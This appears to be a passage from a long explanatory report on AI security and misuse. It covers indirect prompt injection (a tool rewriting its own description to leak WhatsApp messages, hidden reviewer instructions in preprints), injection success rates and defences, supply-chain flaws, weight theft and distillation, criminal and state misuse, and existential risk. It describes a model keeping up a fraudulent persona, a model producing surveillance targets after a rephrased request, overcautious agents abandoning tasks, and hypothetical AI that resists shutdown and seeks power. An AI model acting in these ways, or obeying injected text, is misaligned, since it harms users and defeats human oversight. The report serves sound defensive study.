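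SmarterArticles describes a more elaborate version, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A user installed a harmless-looking tool that offered a "random fact of the day", alongside a legitimate tool for WhatsApp. The first tool later changed its own description, which the model reads to learn how to use it, to include instructions to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's phone number. The agent sent them through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so asking for approval of the malicious tool gave no protection.

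That was only a demonstration with published code, but people have used simpler injections in practice. Rescorla cites the discovery in 2025 of 18 scientific preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review, although nobody knows how many reviews they changed. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against agents. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point saw detections of hidden injections rise about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts it observed.

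### How often injections succeed

*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. These rates may understate the danger from automated attackers. In a copy of the competition, OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers.

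Anthropic's system card has some of the most detailed recent figures. The table shows results for Fable 5.1 against attackers who made up to 200 attempts per scenario, or 10 for browsing. The extra safeguards are filters that look for injected instructions and, for browsing, a second classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with extra safeguards | Scenarios broken with extra safeguards |
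|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The rates depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan built both coding attackers and trained them on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic calls this highly permissive, because a real attacker wouldn't know the target so well and would risk detection after repeated failures. The browsing attacks were written against an older model and then reused. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a browsing test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. The stronger coding attacker later succeeded against the same model in all 40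 coding scenarios, with or without the extra filters.

The coding results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. When Fable 5.1's separate filter for cyberattacks flags a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came from its answers. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this weakness, which came from how Anthropic had combined the filter and the two models.

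Companies are difficult to compare because they publish different test results. When VentureBeat compared safety documents in 2026, it found prompt-injection results for four kinds of task for Claude Opus 4.8, a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since published more results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% when the attack came directly through chat and 3.77% when it was hidden in material that an agent processed. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

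A system that has resisted every attack so far may still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) discussed an email assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that had withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. If those attempts were a random sample of all the attacks it would ever face, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 attacks would succeed, and real attackers also improve. Willison thought that training had made prompt injection much harder, but still advised against using an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

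### Defences and what they cost

Developers can try to stop the model from obeying hidden instructions, limit the damage if it does, or keep untrusted text from influencing decisions about what to do.

A filter reads each document before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like an instruction, while training teaches the model to ignore such text. In an earlier browsing test, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no filters, 7.6% with its old filters and 1.4% with improved ones. But a filter can discard a legitimate email that happens to contain instructions, and an overly cautious model can abandon the user's task whenever something looks suspicious. An attacker could then stop an agent from working just by sending it a suspicious message.

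Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it better at resisting them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool produced 7,132 successful attacks on a small model and another produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the one trained on the smaller collection in 11. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that a tool that finds one good trick tends to reword it thousands of times, so the larger collection may contain few new ideas.

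The same team then rewarded its attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check that each action served the user's request before taking it. Standard attacks on the resulting agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

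The second approach, least privilege, gives each part of a system only the access that its task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read messages but not to send them. If it can't send messages or reach the outside in any other way, the hostile email may still mislead the model, but step 4 of the attack fails. The drawback is that the assistant can't answer email either. A common compromise is to ask the user before each risky action, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them, and in the WhatsApp demonstration the agent used a tool that the user had already approved.

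The third approach changes the system's design. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system called CaMeL, which uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a set of rules, such as sending data from a private file to an unknown address.

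When asked to summarise the inbox, the first model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the second model summarise them and shows the result. The program contains no step for sending mail, and the hidden text can't add one, because the first model wrote the program before the hostile email was opened. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without this protection. CaMeL performs worst when the right plan depends on what a document says, as in "do what Bob asks in his last email".

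Rescorla points out that such designs are built on the assumption that an attacker will fool the model, and that they protect against harmful actions but not against false content. The hidden text in the 18 preprints would still work, because it was only meant to produce a favourable review. A hostile email could also make the summary wrong. Still, for an agent that can spend money or delete files, a rule enforced by ordinary software is much stronger protection than a low attack success rate in tests.

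### Flaws and tampering in the supply chain

Some attacks on AI systems don't involve prompts. In *Probllama* (2024), the security company Wiz described a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. When Ollama downloads a model, it receives a list of files, each with a "digest", a string of 64 letters and digits that identifies the file's contents. Ollama used the digest to determine where to save the file, but it didn't check that the string was a digest. A hostile server could send a file path instead, make Ollama overwrite other files on the machine, and use those files to run its own code. The attacker could then read or replace the models on that machine and see what users sent to them. The developers fixed the flaw by checking the format of the string.

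Attackers can also tamper with software before its users install it. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used packages, and Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated the attacks. One of the packages was LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a program use models from many companies. Gateways are attractive targets because they hold keys to several AI services. The attackers got in through compromised packages and malicious proposals for code changes, then added a program that stole passwords and access keys from the computers developers used to build their software. They made money from the stolen keys by working with ransomware and extortion groups.

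Add-ons for agents carry a similar risk. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, has a public marketplace of "skills" that extend what it can do. Some packages posing as skills contained hidden code that could use OpenClaw's broad access to the computer to steal files or download more malware. The marketplace now scans every skill automatically.

### Stealing weights and copying abilities

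A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself. RAND's 2024 report on weight security described what such a theft is worth and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
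| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable organisations, such as leading states' cyber agencies |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also stop amateurs. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and strengthening the interfaces through which staff and software use the weights. It judged that protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. Describing which attackers a company can resist is more informative than listing its security products, but a company can't easily prove it would survive a level 5 attack if it has never faced one.

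Where an AI company stores its model weights matters because an intruder can get into other parts of the company without reaching them. For example, an attacker might break into its payroll and messaging systems through a supplier's software.

Such a break-in would reveal little about which RAND level protects the weights, because a company can guard its weights far more closely than its payroll. But the attacker could use the stolen messages to impersonate someone with access to the weights, so the separation between the two kinds of system has to hold even after the business systems have been breached.

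Distillation can copy a model's abilities without a break-in. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. A company that does it to another company's model without permission gets an approximate copy of some abilities, but not the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes unauthorised distillation campaigns to seven labs based in China and gives totals for five of them.

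| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods. DeepSeek's averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. These counts and attributions are Anthropic's, and Anthropic competes with these labs, but it describes the methods in some detail. The labs mostly worked through proxy services, which opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or access keys. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool.

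The labs particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Anthropic normally returns only a coded reference to this text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

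Some of the traffic came from the labs' own customers. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude without telling the customers who made them, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One engineer revealed live passwords from several large Chinese companies this way. The weak point for these customers was their supplier, and they could not have detected the forwarding from the answers they received.

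Anthropic now looks for signs that many accounts belong to one organisation, blocks suspicious requests, shows only summaries of the model's reasoning and can ask users to prove their identity. These measures make distillation harder but probably can't end it. Rescorla notes that OpenAI was reportedly serving more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025, so even a campaign of several million exchanges is a small share of a large company's traffic and can look like ordinary use.

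Stolen weights give the thief an exact copy of the model, including its training to refuse harmful requests, although the thief can train that away. A student model trained on the original's answers may have many of the same abilities without ever having learned to refuse. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

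### Patching a bug and retraining a model

The flaw in Ollama was in a particular piece of code. Once the developers knew about it, they could add a check that rejects anything except 64 hexadecimal digits, and another programmer could read the check and confirm that it covers every possible input. A patch like this stops the attack completely on every machine where it is installed, rather than just making it less likely to work.

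A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions comes from billions of weights that also enable it to follow the user's instructions, and nobody can read through them to find the faulty part. Developers can retrain the model on examples of the attack, which changes how it responds to those examples and, they hope, to similar ones. But they can't test every possible wording, and the model may respond differently to the same input on another try. In the stronger coding test of Fable 5.1, the extra filters stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in 36 of the 40 scenarios at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved.

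Patches protect only the people who install them, and Wiz still found many vulnerable Ollama servers open to the internet weeks after the fix was released. Some flaws are so deep in a system's design that fixing them would mean rebuilding it. Even so, owners can check that a patch has closed a hole, whereas with a better-trained model they know only that the known attacks work less often.

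## Deliberate malicious use of AI

The cloned-voice frauds showed that an AI system with no security flaw can still help someone commit a crime. How much danger this adds depends partly on what that person could have done without AI.

### Uplift and expected harm

"Uplift" means how much more harm a person can do with AI than with other available means, such as search engines, textbooks and hired accomplices. A chatbot that only repeats the first page of search results therefore gives almost no uplift, however alarming its answer looks. In its September 2026 report on misuse of its model Claude, Anthropic assesses uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Roughly, speed is how fast an attacker works, scale is how many targets one attacker can handle, and depth is how far the attacker gets into each one.

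A simple formula connects these gains to harm:

expected harm per year = number of actors × chance that each one tries × chance of success × harm per success

The invented numbers below describe two very different groups with the same expected harm.

| | Petty fraudsters | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 1% |
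| Harm per success | $5,000 | $1 billion |
| Successes per year | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $10 million |

Suppose that AI doubles the chance of success for both groups. Expected harm rises to $20 million in each case. Successful frauds would rise from 2,000 a year to 4,000, and banks would soon notice. Successful attacks by the organised groups would rise from one a century to two, which would be much harder to detect. The chance of a decade without any such attack would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence about whether AI had doubled the danger.

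AI could also let weak actors attempt what only strong ones could do before. Imagine 10,000 people who want to cause a billion-dollar disaster, each with a 1% chance of trying in a given year. If AI raised their chance of success from practically zero to 1 in 10,000, they would add $10 million a year of expected harm, as much as the ten organised groups caused originally.

The four factors affect each other. Anthropic points out that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the payoff about the same, so more targets become worth attacking. A higher chance of success should also lead more people to try.

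### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's report describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Only one, a distillation case, involved the company's most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos.

The espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. One of its operators was a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard.

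Spies used to write a hacking tool, use it until security companies learned to detect it, and then spend time writing another. In this operation, AI agents tested the tools against security products and rewrote any that were detected until they no longer were. The people involved mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

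In other cases, attackers used AI to target dozens of organisations. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42, many of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist then built a site where anyone could search for people affiliated with a political movement, and ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen AI access keys. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

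According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Autonomy therefore seems to increase the number of attacks more than the harm each one does.

Attackers can also do worse by handing an attack over to AI. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes a hacker who chose a DeepSeek model because other companies' safeguards blocked this kind of misuse. The attacks the model ran by itself failed because they couldn't get past login checks, while the hacker's manual attacks succeeded. This is only one case, but it is unusual because an attacker's results with and without AI can be compared.

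*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

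The score adds its three parts, whereas the expected-harm formula multiplies its factors. If the parts were multiplied, someone who had built working malware but not yet used it would get zero for impact and so zero overall. Adding them still flags that person, which helps a team decide whom to investigate. But the score measures how worrying an account looks, so the rise from 33% to 56% isn't a measured rise in harm.

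The results also depend on which accounts were included. Guru and colleagues used only those with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. 560 of them developed malware with it, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some techniques that imply the attacker has already broken in became slightly more common during the year, which is some evidence of a real change in behaviour.

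Google has reported a similar change, using evidence that covers more than the users of one model. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's September 2026 report drew on break-ins investigated by its security business Mandiant, its wider tracking of attackers, and activity on its own platforms. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* cites a campaign from that report in which attackers used agents to harvest login details on a mass scale in under six hours. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes another case, in which a group aligned with Chinese interests ran an openly available model inside its victims' own cloud systems, which left less of a trail than a commercial model would have.

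Google went further in November with *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Mancini (2026) explains in The Hill that attackers now have AI systems continuously scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes, and build an attack on that flaw, without human involvement. However, the stage that Google thinks attackers have reached on its own scale still involves at least one human operator. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were exploiting unfixed problems faster and more widely, without groundbreaking methods. Google also promoted a defensive product in the same announcement. The headline probably overstates the change, but the underlying trend matches Anthropic's cases.

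### Counting the reports

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public list of such attacks and a second list of 154 freely available AI programs for hacking. By 17 November 2026 the first list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), held 289 reported attacks since January 2023, each graded by the evidence that AI was used. It rated 146 as confirmed, meaning that a model provider, victim, government or lead investigator had said the attacker used AI and had evidence such as recovered prompts. Another 110 had strong evidence, such as code that a security firm judged to be AI-written. The remaining 33 were suspected.

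| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself, alone or partly supervised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

According to the site, these are counts of published reports, and many attacks are never made public. The number of reports could double because attacks doubled or because twice as many companies started publishing. The share in the last column is somewhat more informative, since a general increase in reporting would raise the counts of both kinds of case. But companies may also prefer to write about autonomous attacks because they are new. Only 57 of the 289 cases had two or more independent publishers, so most cases depend on a single account.

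Companies' own case studies have a stronger selection effect. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so someone who treated them as a random sample would overestimate the skill of the average offender. Published cases can also make misuse look more severe than it usually is. They can make it look less common than it is too, because Anthropic can't see attackers who escape detection or run open models on their own machines.

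It is even harder to know what would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts and extortion. Suppose a gang like this breaks into 40 companies with AI and would have broken into 30 without it. All 40 count as AI-assisted attacks, but AI has added only ten. None of the published threat reports has a comparison group that would let readers estimate how many break-ins would have happened without AI, so the reports are much better evidence that criminals use AI than of how much it adds.

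### Fraud, impersonation and sexual images

Fraud comes closest to the first column of the expected-harm table. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 90 for each person. Victims used in-app coins to pay for further messages and matches.

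The studio still recruited about one real person for every three AI personas to handle live video calls and social media contacts, which made the apps look authentic. Romance fraud is much older than chatbots, so AI mainly helped the studio operate at a larger scale, keeping thousands of conversations going without hiring thousands of staff.

A filter that judges one conversation at a time would have trouble distinguishing this fraud from harmless role-play. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and nothing within a conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few exchanges, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress, but its replies stayed in character.

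Impersonation can be used for espionage as well as theft. Gizmodo reports that attackers traced to Iran made realistic fake images with Google's Gemini to deceive their targets. They let the model choose details such as camera angles and lighting, which would once have required some skill in photography or editing.

Similar tools can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image of a real person without their consent. The offender may be a classmate or a former partner with no technical skill. A fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even when everyone knows it is fake, whereas a fraud usually fails if the victim recognizes it. An offender can also blackmail the subject by threatening to publish the image. Image models with public weights run on private computers, where no company can impose filters. Almost anyone who tries to make such an image will therefore succeed, so the main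 barriers are the law and the platforms that host images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Influence operations and surveillance

Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, have had less success with AI. In one of nine that Anthropic describes, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, changing its political position according to who was paying. Few real readers seem to have responded. Anthropic put the operation in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far such material spreads, because it found no sign that the articles had reached beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

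A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category through radio. Its operator used Claude to write scripts and news items that a local FM station broadcast every day. Text had become easy to produce in both cases, but only the radio operation already had an audience. Anthropic shut down several of the operations before they could build a following, so their low reach may partly reflect early detection.

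Governments that use AI for surveillance often already have the data and the power to act on it, and lack only the staff to build the software and read the results. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used the model to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At the operator's request, it can produce a report on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

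Safeguards worked unevenly against this kind of use. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for police "control". The expected-harm formula suits such cases badly because there may be only one actor, who is almost certain to try and to succeed. Much of the harm also comes later, through arrests or fear that nobody records as an AI incident.

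### Biological, chemical and other weapons

Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had the hardware. Its one known test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong.

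Researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI helps beginners with tasks relevant to biological weapons, by giving some beginners access to AI and others only the internet. The results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with AI did better than them on three. The models often scored higher alone than with a beginner using them, which suggests that the beginners weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

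*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 models without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. They had no written procedures and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

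Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

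A common explanation for such results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and that a chatbot can't easily put into words. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date. Only another trial with beginners could show whether better advice leads to better laboratory work.

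Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of relevant laboratory experience between them, but their claim is hard to reconcile with a trial in which about 95% of beginners failed even with a laboratory and eight weeks to practise. By contrast, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. It also describes how a drug-discovery model, run in reverse, generated designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, though anyone who wanted to use one would still have to make it.

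The laboratory trial didn't test whether an attacker could obtain the materials, since Hong and colleagues supplied them. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well society controls access to materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis in which cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. In *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder points to weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and in US rules for risky research. If suppliers reliably refused dangerous orders, better advice from a chatbot would matter much less.

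The people in Anthropic's five biology cases probably don't face these barriers. All were working scientists, most with some connection to a state or military institution, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher worked with Claude over several weeks to plan bird flu experiments. Filters kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

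Malicious use requires an intention to harm, so these five cases may not be malicious use. The same experiment can help develop either a vaccine or a weapon, and a skilled person with bad intentions would describe it as vaccine research. Anthropic concludes that filters can't detect intent in such work and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological capabilities only to users they have verified. That would inconvenience honest researchers, and it wouldn't affect models from companies without such checks.

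### The same abilities in defence

Defenders can use many of the same abilities, especially in computer security, where attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. A "zero-day" exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

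A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need ten days to work out an attack from a software update, and a company is safe because it installs updates within seven. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for six days. To avoid this, it would have to install updates within a day, which is difficult for a hospital or a factory that has to test each change first.

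The attackers Google described in November are shortening this time by using AI to turn software updates into attacks. According to Mancini, Google's defensive product combines AI models with automatic patching and is meant to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

Developers can also control who uses a model's hacking abilities. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic's most capable models block plainly harmful requests, such as requests for ransomware, while a verification programme lets security professionals keep using Claude for tasks that attackers and defenders share. Before widely releasing its strongest model, the company also studies what the model could do in an attack. These measures can give defenders a head start, but only until attackers get a similar model from a company without such checks.

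Defensive AI helps less against some other kinds of misuse. A software update cannot protect a parent who hears a child's cloned voice on the phone, and detecting a fake image of someone does little for that person once classmates have seen it.

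## Existential risk from AI: routes, evidence and doubts

None of the crimes described so far came close to threatening humanity's survival, but many researchers think AI could. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that hundreds of them have signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate people.

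### Extinction, collapse and lost freedom

In an influential 2013 definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a desirable future. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined it more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

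Ord divides existential catastrophes into three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors lack the means to recover, and a permanent loss of freedom under rulers whom nobody can remove. The death tolls differ enormously, but Ord groups the outcomes together because in each case humanity permanently loses nearly all of the good futures it could have had.

Grouping permanent tyranny with extinction depends on caring a great deal about future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war ends human history. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably disagree, and would also see permanent tyranny as far less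 bad than extinction.

A catastrophe need not be existential. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within a few years, but the population recovered over the next two centuries. Chin (2025), however, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones rather than a separate category, and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

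### Losing control of AI systems

The best-known route to an existential catastrophe starts with misaligned AI systems that are more capable than people. Kasirzadeh explains that the argument for this route usually relies on two claims from Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off.

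Bostrom's example is an extremely intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate people, but it would make fewer paperclips if they switched it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even by killing them. It could make more with more metal, energy and computers, so it has a reason to take those too, and eventually the material in human bodies. Each gain in computing power would also make it better at getting the next one.

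The modern worry about existential risk from AI is that training could produce a misaligned model without its developers noticing. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for this risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
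| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They gain so much power that humanity permanently loses its own | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%, although Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises look much stronger now that companies compete to sell AI agents. Setting both to 100% would double the result to about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and whether people would notice and correct failures before the systems became too powerful to stop.

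People could also lose control of AI gradually, which Chin treats as a separate risk. They might hand over one decision after another because AI makes each one better or more cheaply, until they could no longer take those decisions back. This risk depends less on a model scheming against its developers than on whether people remain able and willing to overrule AI.

### Deliberate use by people

Someone could also use AI to cause an existential catastrophe on purpose. For example, an attacker could use it to help engineer a pandemic by designing a pathogen, obtaining the materials, producing it and releasing it too widely for any response to contain. The evidence on how much current models help with such work is mixed, but *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments have relied too much on the difficulty of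 practical laboratory skills.

Even a successful attack of this kind would more likely be catastrophic than existential. To be existential, it would have to kill almost everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. Causing this deliberately would also take an unusual motive, because most states and armed groups want to survive and benefit from winning. They would have no reason to use a weapon that kills everyone, although they might build one as a deterrent or release it by mistake.

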